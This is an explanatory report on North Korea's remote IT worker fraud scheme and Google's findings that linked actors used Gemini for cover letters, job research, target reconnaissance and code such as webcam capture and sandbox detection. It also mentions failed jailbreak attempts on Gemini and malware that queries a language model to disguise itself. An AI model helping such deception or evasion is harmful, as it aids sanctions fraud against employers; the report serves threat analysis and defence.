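# Google's Findings on North Korean IT Workers and Their Use of Gemini

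## What is the North Korean IT worker scheme, and how does Google see it?

North Korea runs a scheme in which its programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and hand most of their pay to the state. They do ordinary work in web development, mobile apps or blockchain software. Many of them live in North Korea, China or Russia, and others in Southeast Asia or Africa, but their employers believe they live much closer to the company. The income funds North Korea's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by the United States and its allies, dated 31 July 2026, on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The workers have good reason to hide who they are, because a UN Security Council resolution obliges member states to send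 home nearly all North Koreans who earn money on their territory.

Google learns about the scheme in two ways. Its security business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins at client organisations, and some of those clients turn out to employ such a worker. North Korean actors also use Google's products. In January 2025 the company's threat analysts reported that some of these actors had asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for cover letters and information about jobs.

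### From false name to payday

The scheme starts with a persona, an invented or stolen identity with its own name, CV, accounts and references. Maintaining a persona takes a lot of work, especially in a second language, and one worker may maintain many. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025), the firm's yearly review of its investigations, describes a suspected worker who used at least 12 personas to look for jobs in the United States and Europe during 2024. Workers use one persona as a reference for another, and in one case two personas competed for the same job at a US company. The CVs often pair a US address with a degree from a foreign university, which makes the degree harder to check. Workers also reuse their own text across CVs. Mandiant found two on one website with different names, phone numbers and careers but the same odd phrases.

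All this takes a lot of routine writing, which a chatbot would be useful for. The governments that issued the July alert list clumsy machine translation as a warning sign, but they add that workers may use large language models to write convincing profiles in languages they don't speak well, which makes the sign less reliable.

Most look for work through recruiters, placement services and freelance platforms, though some approach companies directly. Lately they have paid for help with this too. The FBI's announcement *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026) describes workers who hire freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to submit as many applications as they can by hand. Other workers rent someone's social media or professional networking account, because years of genuine activity make an applicant look real.

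Video interviews are difficult for workers using someone else's name, and Mandiant has often seen suspected workers refuse to appear on camera. The workers therefore rely on paid facilitators outside North Korea for tasks that require showing a face, being there in person or having a local address. Facilitators attend interviews, verify false identities and give fingerprints. One took an in-person drug test for a worker whom a US company had hired. Only some of them know they are part of the scheme. According to the FBI, workers look for Americans who are short of money, because they are less likely to ask questions, and have threatened violence against people to keep them involved.

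The company then ships the worker a laptop, which has to go to an address outside North Korea. In a 2023 case that Mandiant investigated, the laptop went to an apartment block in a large US city, where law enforcement later found the apartment empty except for the box. The worker was connecting through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. When the VPN occasionally dropped, the company's logs recorded IP addresses in China. The employer suspected nothing until law enforcement contacted it.

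Other facilitators run laptop farms, where they keep laptops from many companies switched on at a local address. They install remote-control software so that workers abroad can log in while the traffic appears to come from the right country. Some attach a small device that carries the keyboard, screen and mouse signals over the internet. The FBI has recently seen workers move to a larger number of farms with fewer laptops in each, so that losing one farm does less damage.

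North Korean IT workers often operate in teams, and the person an employer deals with may change with the time of day. They also hold several jobs at once. Increasingly, a North Korean gets the job and then pays a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, a fraction of the salary to do the work. The governments behind the July alert say many of the workers are highly skilled, but SecurityWeek reported that managers who spoke to Mandiant complained of below-average work. These accounts could both be true if skilled workers take on too many jobs.

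The last step is getting the money to North Korea. Workers try to avoid direct deposit and ask to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service. Often they give the employer the bank account of a third party, who keeps a cut and forwards the rest. The U.S. Treasury's March 2026 press release *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (DPRK is the country's official abbreviation) describes a later stage, in which Nguyen Quang Viet, who heads a company in Vietnam, converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. IT workers had earned some of that money. The FBI estimates that the North Korean state receives 85 to 90% of what the workers earn.

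### What the employer risks

A company takes on legal risk as soon as it pays a North Korean IT worker. The US Treasury can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations on a strict-liability basis, so it doesn't have to show that the company knew the worker was North Korean. Such payments may also break the law in Japan, South Korea and many other countries.

It is harder to establish how often the workers steal data. The FBI says they "almost always exfiltrate data" because most of them have to record their screens as a log of their daily work. Mandiant found direct malicious activity in fewer than five of its 2024 investigations. These statements can be partly reconciled, because a recording made on the worker's own machine takes data out of the company but leaves little for an investigator to find on the employer's machine.

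In at least two of Mandiant's 2024 cases, North Korean IT workers who had been found out demanded money in return for not publishing company data. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), describes a large theft from the blockchain game Munchables. In March 2024, a North Korean developer working inside the project apparently drained $62.5 million in cryptocurrency. The thieves had trouble moving the money and returned it the next day.

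### How big is it?

Eleven governments issued the July 2026 alert. Naharnet's *US, allies warn N. Korean IT workers funding country's weapons program* (2026) lists them as the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Australia. The alert includes no figures for the number of workers or the money involved. The newest official figures are in the FBI's October announcement, which refers to "thousands" of workers and dozens of teams that hire facilitators.

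*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, Google Threat Intelligence Group's January 2025 report on Gemini, also put the number of North Korean workers involved in the thousands, and said the scheme had affected hundreds of US companies. The public headcount is therefore no more exact 21 months later. Both figures are only orders of magnitude, and neither the FBI nor Google explains how it arrived at them.

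In October 2025, the sanctions monitors, who represent the same eleven governments, gave a narrower estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China. They called that the overwhelming majority and found delegations in seven other countries. Taken literally, this implies a total of perhaps two thousand, at the very bottom of "thousands". The count may leave out people who work from inside North Korea.

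The U.S. Treasury puts the scheme's 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million. This must be an estimate, though the press release gives no method or margin of error. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year, which puts the Treasury's figure at the top. Divided among 2,000 workers, $800 million is $400,000 each, and among 5,000 it is $160,000. Earning $400,000 would take several good salaries at once. Either the workers hold many jobs each, or there are more of them than the monitors counted, or the total is too high. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

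The claim of "hundreds of US companies" is better supported, because a single criminal case is nearly enough to support it. A 2024 US grand jury indictment accused one facilitator of helping workers use more than 60 stolen identities at more than 300 US companies, bringing in at least $6.8 million. The money was earned from October 2020 to October 2023, according to Information Age's *Fake IT workers funnel millions to North Korea*, and some 35 Americans were left with false tax liabilities. Microsoft cites a US government finding of over 300 companies for 2020 to 2022, but these may well be the same companies, so the two counts shouldn't be added together. "Hundreds" is therefore a minimum. The revenue averages only about $23,000 per company, so either many of the jobs were short or prosecutors traced only part of the pay.

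Security leaders at Mandiant and Google Cloud have since given a much higher estimate. In CyberScoop's *North Korean operatives have infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies*, they say that hundreds of Fortune 500 firms have hired these workers, which would mean at least two in five. They could be right, since Mandiant talks to many large companies. But this was a remark to a reporter, and the indictment is a better basis for an estimate.

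### Where Google's knowledge comes from

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks state-backed hackers, influence campaigns and serious cybercrime, and protects Google's users from them. Mandiant, which is also part of Google, works for outside organisations, usually after a security incident, and GTIG uses its findings in its reports.

Mandiant described the scheme in a September 2024 blog post, "Staying a Step Ahead". According to the summary in *Mandiant uncovers North Korean scheme to infiltrate IT departments* (Mitchell, 2024), the firm tracks the workers as UNC5267 and dates their activity to 2018. HR Dive noted that UNC5267 has no central organisation. Mandiant had no confirmed case of espionage at that point. Its principal analyst, Michael Barnhart, worried more about what the workers' access would allow, and warned that the regime could one day order them to disable major companies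 "overnight". GTIG's 2025 reports build on this post. The April report, *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025), starts from it and describes how the scheme has spread.

The evidence behind the post came from victim organisations: connection logs, the software on company laptops, shipping addresses, and what colleagues and managers remembered. Such evidence can show whether a company hired a given persona, where the laptop went, and how the worker connected to it. It can also link cases, as when suspected workers in two separate investigations gave the same shipping address.

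It has blind spots, though. Many of Mandiant's 2024 cases began with a tip from law enforcement, so they lean towards networks the authorities already knew about. Mandiant has found connections through one VPN service, Astrill, in 72% of its investigations since 2022, but that figure covers only workers who were caught, and those who use something else may be harder to catch. Collier points out that when staff use their own computers, investigators have no shipping address or software inventory to work from. And when a worker passes the job to a freelancer in another country, such as Pakistan or Nigeria, the North Korean may not show up in the employer's records.

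Mandiant examines the employer's systems, so the most important gap in its evidence about AI use is the worker's own computer. That computer may be several connections away from the company laptop, and whatever he types into a chatbot there never reaches the employer's logs.

Data from Google's own services fills part of that gap. GTIG tracks the infrastructure of known groups through technical signals and matches those signals to accounts on Google's platforms. For the January 2025 report, its analysts, partly with the help of a language model, reviewed the prompts that such accounts had entered in the Gemini web application. They could see both the requests and Gemini's replies, including refusals. No victim's records would contain these exchanges.

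But this approach only works for accounts that GTIG can tie to an actor it already tracks. A worker with a new account and a reliable VPN looks like any other job seeker. GTIG acknowledges that many of the prompts it did find "would be common for anyone researching and applying for jobs". They are suspicious because of who wrote them, so the finding is only as reliable as the attribution of the account. Google also doesn't see what people do with other companies' chatbots or with models on their own hardware. GTIG offered both as possible reasons why it had found so little Russian use of Gemini, and they also apply to North Koreans.

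GTIG also can't tell from a request for a cover letter whether the person sent it or whether a company hired him because of it. Mandiant can see the hire, but not who or what wrote the letter. To show that Gemini helped a North Korean get hired, investigators would need both kinds of record for the same person.

Governments' agreement with Google about the scheme is slightly weaker corroboration than it seems, because the two rely partly on the same evidence. Mandiant has historically drawn on government disclosures, defectors' accounts, open sources and its own responses to intrusions to describe North Korea's cyber units. It also supplied information for the eleven governments' sanctions report.

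## What did GTIG find North Korean actors doing with Gemini?

GTIG judged that the North Koreans who asked Gemini for cover letters and job information were probably helping to place IT workers abroad. The finding takes up a few paragraphs of *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which Google published on 29 January 2025. Most of the report is about hackers and propagandists working for Iran, China and Russia.

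### How the analysts found the prompts

With help from a language model, the analysts read prompts from accounts they had already tied to state-backed groups. They wanted to know how these groups use AI and whether any of those uses amounted to a new kind of attack. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a Google spokesperson said they did the research over the course of 2024, so the findings apply to Gemini as it was that year.

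Google Threat Intelligence Group sorted users into government-backed hacking groups, which it calls APT actors, and groups that run influence campaigns. It had no separate category for IT workers and put the job queries under the hacking groups. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone also searched Gemini's traffic for suspicious cover letters.

GTIG found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. Nine of the groups were North Korean, compared with more than 20 Chinese groups, over ten Iranian ones and three Russian ones. These counts don't show how much each group used Gemini. GTIG does report that Iranian and Chinese groups used it most, and that one Iranian group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian hackers' use, but it gives no comparable share for North Korea.

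The North Korean section also gives no prompt counts, number of accounts or dates, so it's unclear whether the job queries went on for months or came from a single afternoon. GTIG doesn't report what happened to the letters either. It says only that the job queries were "of note". Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* called the IT worker scheme "another core focus" of the North Korean users, but there is no way to know that without counts.

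Numbers are often missing in this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of AI-generated content in scams and fraud as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and harmful it is remain limited.

### The job queries

GTIG lists six uses that it connects with the scheme:

- generating cover letters from job postings
- drafting work proposals
- looking up average salaries
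- asking about jobs on LinkedIn
- asking for the best Discord servers for freelancers (Discord is a chat platform with many topic-based communities)
- something it calls "exchange with overseas employees"

GTIG doesn't explain what the last item means. In the detailed passage, GTIG calls it "information about overseas employee exchanges", which could mean staff exchange programmes or conversations with colleagues abroad.

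In the same passage, GTIG attributes nearly all of this to one North Korea-backed group, which it doesn't name. The exception is the Discord query, which appears only in the summary list. So although nine North Korean groups used Gemini, the evidence about jobs mostly concerns one of them.

The cover letters and proposals are the most telling items. A user generates a cover letter by pasting a job posting into Gemini and asking for a letter that answers it. A proposal serves the same purpose on freelance platforms, where workers bid for projects.

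North Koreans wrote such applications before chatbots were widely available, though sometimes clumsily. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mandiant found a suspected North Korean applicant who promised in a cover letter that "the world will see the great result from my hands". Insurance Journal's *N. Koreans Steal LinkedIn Resumes to Get Remote Work at Crypto Firms* (2022) reports that another user's profile contained nearly identical language, and that applicants were copying details from real people's profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. Even so, Mandiant had identified several suspected North Korean personas that won freelance work.

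This gives a rough baseline for judging what Gemini could add. The workers could already write applications and get hired. A chatbot would improve their English and let them send a new letter for every posting instead of reusing the same text under different names. The new letters might matter more to investigators, who have used repeated phrases to link personas. But GTIG published none of the letters, so nobody outside Google can compare them with the older ones.

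The nine groups also used Gemini to research possible targets, including companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, the US and South Korean militaries, German defence organisations and South Korea's nuclear power plants. They asked for help with code, such as a program to record from a webcam, checks to detect when malware was running in a researcher's test environment, and a new version of a tool that steals data from the Chrome browser.

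### Why GTIG linked the queries to the scheme

The job queries would look innocent coming from anybody else, so GTIG's case depends on who was asking. Its analysts interpreted the queries using what they knew about the IT workers. Outsiders can't verify that the accounts were tied to North Korea because GTIG doesn't publish the technical signals it used, presumably to keep the group from learning what to change.

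GTIG judges that the use is "likely related" to the placement of clandestine workers. It reserves "high confidence" for a much safer prediction, that North Korean hackers will remain interested in AI.

The cover letters and proposals are fairly convincing evidence of a link to IT workers, because North Korean state hackers have few other reasons to bid for freelance work. The salary and LinkedIn queries are weaker evidence, because North Korean hackers also pose as recruiters, and a fake recruiter needs to know what a job pays. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one such group, UNC2970, looking up job roles and salaries to prepare phishing messages. But a recruiter doesn't need a cover letter, so the combination still suggests someone applying for jobs. It is not quite proof, since an attacker could also pose as an applicant to get a company to open a file.

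GTIG had firmer evidence for some of the target research than for the job queries. One group asked Gemini about organisations that it had also tried to attack with phishing and malware, in campaigns Google had already detected. GTIG does not report matching the job queries to activity outside Gemini, such as an application to a company whose job posting someone had pasted into Gemini.

It is also unclear who made the job queries. The IT workers have no central organisation, yet GTIG attributes the queries to what it calls an APT actor. Hackers may have been writing applications for the workers, or workers may have been sharing accounts or infrastructure with a hacking group. Members of a hacking group may even have been looking for jobs themselves, which would be the most worrying possibility for an employer. GTIG says only that the activity would likely support efforts by "North Korean nationals"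 to get hired, which is consistent with all three explanations.

### Why Gemini could hardly have refused

A cover letter for a fake applicant can be identical to one for a real applicant. The deception is in the name on the letter and the person who does the job, and Gemini has no information about either.

AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that the harmful part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a company would therefore have to stop it from writing emails at all. The trade-off is at least as bad for cover letters. Refusing to write them would turn away a huge number of honest job seekers, including people who need help because they are writing in a second language. It would barely hinder the North Koreans, who could write the letters themselves or use another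 chatbot.

Detecting this misuse therefore means looking at the account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the information a company could use to detect misuse: the prompt and the model's first reply, the rest of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. The prompt and reply are almost useless when the request is for a single cover letter. The user's history could help, for instance if one account asked for letters in five different names. In this case, background information from GTIG's tracking of North Korean groups made it possible to detect the misuse.

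Looking that far has drawbacks. The DeepMind paper mentions privacy and the friction that identity checks create for users. Identity checks would also be a weak defence against this scheme in particular, because its workers use stolen identities and pay other people to pass checks for them.

Still, judging an account after the fact is easier than judging a prompt as it arrives. AI Snake Oil points out that an analyst may have hundreds of queries to go on, and can use a past attack as evidence of the user's intent. But by the time an analyst links an account to North Korea, its user may already have sent the letters. GTIG says in general terms that it disrupts actors who misuse Gemini, but it doesn't say what happened to the accounts behind the job queries, or when.

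### The fake profile photo didn't come from Gemini

GTIG describes North Korean actors using Gemini for job-related queries, but none of those queries involved creating a persona. GTIG's evidence that IT workers used AI for their false identities is in a separate box on North Korea's "AI toolkit", which covers tools other than Gemini.

That evidence is one profile photo, used by a suspected IT worker. It looked noticeably like several different images on the internet, which GTIG took as a sign that it was made with a manipulation tool. GTIG doesn't identify the tool. One photo is thin evidence, but other findings support the same conclusion. Mandiant's September 2024 material on the workers already included AI-generated profile pictures, according to SecurityWeek's *Mandiant Offers Clues to Spotting and Stopping North Korean Fake IT Workers*. Palo Alto Networks later found scores of email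 addresses probably tied to IT workers in data from a breach of Cutout.pro, an AI image-editing service.

The same box describes accounts that IT workers held on other services. Two of these services, Monica and Ahrefs, offer writing assistance, which GTIG says "could potentially" help people who aren't fluent in the language they work in. GTIG saw the accounts but doesn't describe what anyone wrote with them. The workers also had accounts with Data Annotation Tech, a company that pays people to help train AI models. GTIG doesn't explain why, but the simplest guess is that this was another paid remote job. If so, these accounts aren't evidence that the workers used AI to deceive anyone.

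The box also covers APT43, a North Korean hacking group. GTIG detected its members visiting image generators, including ones that make realistic human portraits. GTIG couldn't tell what they were using AI tools for, and it doesn't connect them with the IT workers.

GTIG's findings about Gemini use the word "personas" in the part on influence campaigns, which covers groups linked to Iran, China and Russia, not North Korea. The examples listed under "create persona" are modest: a logo for an Iranian group and a company profile of a media firm for a Chinese one.

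### What GTIG concluded

GTIG concluded that threat actors were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". This conclusion covered everyone in the study, from Chinese hackers asking about Microsoft Outlook to Iranian propagandists polishing headlines, and GTIG made no separate judgement about the IT workers. It had asked whether anyone had found a new AI-enabled technique for attack or abuse, which is a more suitable question for hackers than for people applying for jobs.

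GTIG compared generative AI with two hacking tools. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made code for breaking into systems through known flaws, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for controlling computers after a break-in. Both are made for security professionals to test a client's defences with permission, but criminals also like them because, like the professionals, they don't have to write everything from scratch. GTIG thought AI would help skilled attackers in a similar way. It thought less skilled attackers would also learn from AI, and so build tools and pick up existing techniques more quickly.

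The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because people can do a lot of damage with a tool that doesn't make anything new possible. It also shows how GTIG was using the word "novel". A beginner who learns a standard technique from Gemini gains a new ability, but GTIG wouldn't call that novel because the technique is old. GTIG told TechTarget that the hackers had been researching "existing and previously published techniques". By that standard, a fluent cover letter could never be novel either, however much it helped someone who writes poor English.

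"Productivity gains" is also an inference from the kinds of tasks threat actors gave Gemini. GTIG writes that AI lets them "move faster and at higher volume", but it gives no figures for their speed or output, with or without AI. The inference is hard to doubt for cover letters, since anyone who has used a chatbot to write one knows that it saves time. But GTIG doesn't say how much time it saved the North Koreans, or whether they sent more applications as a result.

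Two researchers at other security companies told TechTarget that GTIG's findings matched their own. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point said attackers were mainly using AI to streamline their daily work, and that his company still saw no sophisticated or previously unseen malware made with it. Their support is useful because Google had an interest in the result. On the day of publication, Google's president of global affairs cited the finding that defenders were "still ahead" while calling for government policies to help American companies keep their lead in AI. But both researchers were talking about hackers, so their comments add little about the IT workers' job applications.

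GTIG presented the judgement as provisional and expected attackers to change their methods as new models and AI agents appeared. The next day, the news article *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) warned readers against complacency.

### Did the safeguards make the difference?

GTIG also reported a handful of attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards, mostly with jailbreak prompts copied from the internet. All of them failed, and Gemini declined openly malicious requests. GTIG concluded that Gemini had produced nothing that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign.

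That last claim is a strong one, given that GTIG itself reports that Gemini gave one North Korean group several versions of the webcam code and another some short pieces of code for detecting a test environment. Both kinds of code have legitimate uses, and perhaps neither was good enough to matter. Alex Delamotte of SentinelLabs, the other researcher TechTarget spoke to, noted that attackers can get a lot of useful code from these models without asking for anything that breaks the rules.

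Venables and Kiel (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, went further than GTIG and credited the safeguards with preventing more disruptive uses of Gemini. They may be right, but the January report isn't enough to establish it. Nothing new appeared, but that could also be because the language models of the time were unlikely to give anyone a breakthrough on their own, as GTIG thought, or because the people who tried to get past the safeguards didn't try very hard.

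The job queries probably didn't trigger Gemini's safeguards. GTIG mentions no refusals for these queries, and it lists writing content among the common tasks Gemini helped with, so Gemini most likely wrote the cover letters the North Korean actors asked for.

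## How did the scheme spread in Europe, and did AI play a part?

On 1 April 2025, two months after its report on Gemini, GTIG reported that North Korean IT workers were becoming more active in Europe. Collier attributes this mainly to pressure in the United States, where the workers were having trouble getting and keeping jobs. The April report doesn't name AI as a cause and mentions it only as something the workers built into software for clients. Later evidence supports the claim that the scheme spread, but gives only a rough idea of its size in Europe.

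### The European cases

The main case is the worker with at least 12 personas, who in late 2024 was applying to several organisations in Europe, particularly in defence and government. The worker built rapport with recruiters, gave them invented references and used some of the personas to vouch for others. Collier doesn't say whether anyone offered this worker a job.

Investigators also found personas looking for work in Germany and Portugal, along with login details for European job sites and companies' staff management software. Employers often take applications through the same software, so a login doesn't prove that a worker was hired.

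The evidence of actual work comes from the United Kingdom, where North Koreans built a hosting platform for a cryptocurrency token called Nodexa, two job marketplaces, and programs that run on the Solana blockchain. They also added pages to existing websites and built a web application that used AI. GTIG doesn't name the clients or say what they paid. The work sounds like ordinary freelancing, unlike the defence jobs in the main case.

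To get these jobs, the workers claimed to come from Italy, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, Ukraine, the United States or Vietnam. They found clients through Upwork, Freelancer and the messaging app Telegram, and took payment in cryptocurrency or through Payoneer and TransferWise, now called Wise.

Upwork said it takes "aggressive action to detect, block and remove bad actors" (Insurance Journal, *North Korean IT Warriors Push to Infiltrate European Firms*, 2025). Wise told Claims Journal that it verifies customers, monitors transactions and deactivates accounts where necessary (*North Korean IT Warriors Push to Infiltrate European Firms*, 2025).

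GTIG also found facilitators in Europe. One worker had helpers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a company laptop that was supposed to be in New York was running in London. This is good evidence of a British facilitator, but the employer may well have been American.

Another investigation examined online infrastructure used by a suspected facilitator and found CVs listing degrees from Belgrade University and home addresses in Slovakia, instructions for using European job sites, and contact details for a broker of false passports. One document explained how to look for work in Serbia and advised using a Serbian time zone when communicating. The files don't show how many jobs resulted.

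### Why Europe?

According to GTIG, the scheme spread to Europe because press coverage and warnings had made American employers more suspicious, the Justice Department had indicted people involved, and workers were running into checks on their right to work in the United States. CSIS points out that these checks can also expose a false identity by flagging personal details that don't match. American authorities had been targeting laptop farms as a priority since March 2024.

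Collier calls this explanation "likely", and others have given the same one. The security company Sophos, which calls the group NICKEL TAPESTRY, reports more targeting of European and Japanese organisations in *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations*, and also gives American awareness and countermeasures as the probable reason. The newsletter writer Uren (2025), in *Bonjour, Fellow IT Workers*, took the move as a sign that US action was having some effect.

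The timing fits, but none of them cites a worker explaining the decision. The workers may have been looking for more employers anyway, since a persona that works in one country takes little effort to try in another. They certainly remained active in the United States. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists the cluster that covers most North Korean IT workers among those its investigators encountered most often in the Americas in 2025. The workers seem to have added Europe to their American business, as Collier also describes it.

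### Extortion and personal computers

GTIG judged that IT workers had attempted extortion more often since late October 2024, and against larger organisations. Workers who had recently lost their jobs threatened to publish their former employer's data, including source code for internal projects, or give it to a competitor. GTIG doesn't say that these cases happened in Europe, so they are better read as signs of a change in the scheme as a whole.

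The rise in extortion has some outside support. The Record's *North Korean IT worker scam spreading to Europe after US law enforcement* notes that in January 2025 the FBI confirmed industry reports of more extortion. The cause is less certain. Collier notes that the rise coincided with US arrests and indictments and suggests "a potential link", with workers turning to extortion to replace lost income. The same report also raises the possibility that workers who lost a job, who used to recommend another of their own personas for it, may have stopped because they suspected that the employer now knew who they were.

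Uren doesn't think the workers needed any pressure to turn to extortion. The most profitable plan for a lazy worker is to collect wages for the bare minimum of work until the company fires him, and then demand money. Sophos also found that workers may steal data within days of starting a job and use it only after they leave, which looks more like planning than panic. But the incentive existed long before October 2024, so it doesn't explain why the attempts increased when they did. Perhaps the workers had always kept the option open and started using it once dismissals became more common.

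The other change was a move into companies that let employees use their own computers to log in to a virtual machine run by the company. GTIG believes the workers had identified such companies as promising, and reported that the workers were operating there by January 2025. These companies are attractive because they have no laptop to post and often can't monitor the employee's own computer.

Sophos found that some workers repeatedly pushed to use a personal computer, which is fairly direct evidence that they preferred it. Using one also means they don't need a facilitator. If workers used personal computers in many European jobs, investigators would have missed some of those jobs.

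### Did the scheme really grow in Europe?

GTIG says it identified "an increase of active operations in Europe", but it published only individual cases and a map, not counts for different years. Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers set their sights on European organizations* describes the map as showing targets in Europe, Asia, Australia and Latin America, while GTIG's own caption calls them countries "impacted" by the workers. A company that rejects a fake applicant is a target, but it has hardly suffered the same harm as one that pays him for a year. The map doesn't separate the two, and there is no earlier map to compare it with.

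Better detection could explain part of the increase. Britain and Germany issued warnings about the workers in 2024, and Mandiant published advice on spotting them that year. Employers and investigators who knew what to look for would have found more cases even if the number of workers had stayed the same. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median North Korean IT worker case in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, so a case that surfaced in late 2024 could easily have begun before the supposed shift.

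Some North Korean IT workers had European jobs well before the second half of 2024, when CSIS says the scheme spread in Europe. The Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* describes a North Korean whom a Serbian token company hired as a developer in about May 2021. CSIS uses what appears to be the same case, in which the worker stole about $175,000 in cryptocurrency, as an example of the 2024 spread.

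The best independent evidence for a shift towards Europe comes from the workers' own files. In *DeceptiveDevelopment*, Havránek and Kálnai (2025), researchers at the security company ESET, examined CVs, schedules, messages and work reports from several teams. The United States was still the priority, but they found a move towards Europe, with targets in France, Poland, Ukraine and Albania. This evidence doesn't depend on how alert European employers were, but it covers only teams that carelessly left their files in public, and the paper doesn't put numbers or dates on the shift.

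The most useful figures come from the identity-management company Okta, whose researchers tracked more than 130 identities linked to the scheme up to mid-2025. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) connects these identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. American firms advertised 73% of the roles. The United Kingdom and Germany each accounted for a little over 2%, or roughly 150 to 250 roles.

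At most 10% of the candidates in Okta's sample reached a follow-up interview. If that rate also held in Britain, these identities got no more than about 15 to 25 follow-up interviews there, and fewer jobs. Okta tracked only a small part of the scheme, so the real numbers must be higher. Its researchers also warn that the sample probably leans towards American targets, so Europe's share may be higher too. Still, nothing here suggests that Europe was close to replacing the United States as the scheme's main target.

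In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, malicious insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers, accounted for 6% of cases worldwide, up from 5% the year before. But Mandiant's chapter on Europe, the Middle East and Africa doesn't mention the workers. It highlights an Iranian espionage group and attacks on a flaw in SAP's business software. The typical time before an intrusion was discovered fell from 27 days to 20 in that region but rose in the Americas, where Mandiant thinks the IT workers probably contributed to the increase.

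This is a reason to doubt that European companies saw many such cases in 2025, though they may still have seen some. The chapter names only a few groups, and a small firm that learns its freelance web developer was North Korean is unlikely to hire Mandiant.

In March 2026, Collier told the Financial Times that North Koreans had set up laptop farms in Britain. According to The Financial News' *Are you sure?* (2026), which summarises the interview, one client, when told about an employee, asked whether Google was completely certain, because he was one of the client's best people. A laptop farm suggests several jobs at once, but the employers may be outside Britain, as with the London laptop.

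European governments have taken the threat seriously. The Korea Daily's *British companies warned amid growing concerns over North Korea’s ‘hoax IT workers’* reports that the British government urged companies to interview applicants in person or on video. That advice came in the same month as Google's report and is not a separate count of cases. Five European governments also signed the July 2026 alert.

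Court cases would be better evidence, but most of the known ones are American. In one, the Justice Department secured a guilty plea from a Ukrainian identity broker. The sanctions monitors reviewed how countries had responded to their 2025 report and credited Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina, all outside Europe, with meaningful steps (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*).

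The spread is probably real, because the workers' own files match what two security companies saw. It is unclear how much of the increase was new activity rather than better detection.

### Did AI help?

Other writers have connected the European cases with AI more readily than GTIG has. CSIS says the workers in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom used "AI-generated synthetic profiles", whereas the April report describes only invented and stolen identities. heise online's *North Korean IT specialists reportedly apply more to European companies* adds AI-generated application photos to its account of Google's findings. *North Korea Uses AI-Generated Workers to Infiltrate European Firms* (Chmura, 2026) goes furthest, combining the cover letters from the Gemini report with the cases in the same three countries. These claims could be true of some workers, but GTIG hasn't shown that the people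 who asked Gemini for cover letters were the ones applying in Europe.

It is still plausible that AI helped the scheme spread to Europe. Workers who apply for jobs in several countries have to write in more languages and adapt their CVs to local habits, and chatbots are good at both. Sophos saw the workers use more generative AI, including writing tools and CV builders, at roughly the time they were turning to Europe. Havránek and Kálnai report that the workers rely heavily on AI to alter photos, and that they swap faces during live video interviews. But these tools are just as useful for American job applications, so they can't by themselves explain a move to Europe.

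The strongest official statement is in IC3's July 2026 alert, where the governments say that workers' increasingly sophisticated methods, including AI, help them hide their identities and "expand their activities globally". The governments presumably know more than they published, but the alert gives no European example. It also came out 15 months after Google's report, when AI tools were better and the workers had had more time to learn them.

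Some details in the April report suggest that the workers could have managed without much help from AI. Workers on British projects could use the English they already needed for American jobs. Several claimed to be from countries such as Vietnam or Malaysia, so clients wouldn't necessarily have expected them to be native English speakers. The workers also had a written guide for Serbia.

AI would have helped the workers most in Germany and Portugal if they applied in German and Portuguese. Collier doesn't say which languages they used, and many technology companies in both countries hire in English.

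## Does later evidence bear out the productivity judgement?

Later evidence mostly supports the judgement for IT workers. Nearly everything other companies have since seen these workers do with AI is something that they, or people they paid, could already do. The most serious challenge is Anthropic's August 2025 report that some workers couldn't do their jobs without its chatbot, Claude. GTIG's own view has changed a good deal since January 2025, but because of hackers rather than IT workers.

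### How GTIG's view changed

GTIG updates its January report in a series called the AI Threat Tracker. In November 2025, Google announced that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". It cited a new kind of malware that calls a language model while it runs, for instance to write its next commands or to disguise its own code from antivirus software. GTIG listed five malicious programs with new AI features, of which three had been used in real operations and two were experiments. It linked only one of the five to a state, Russia.

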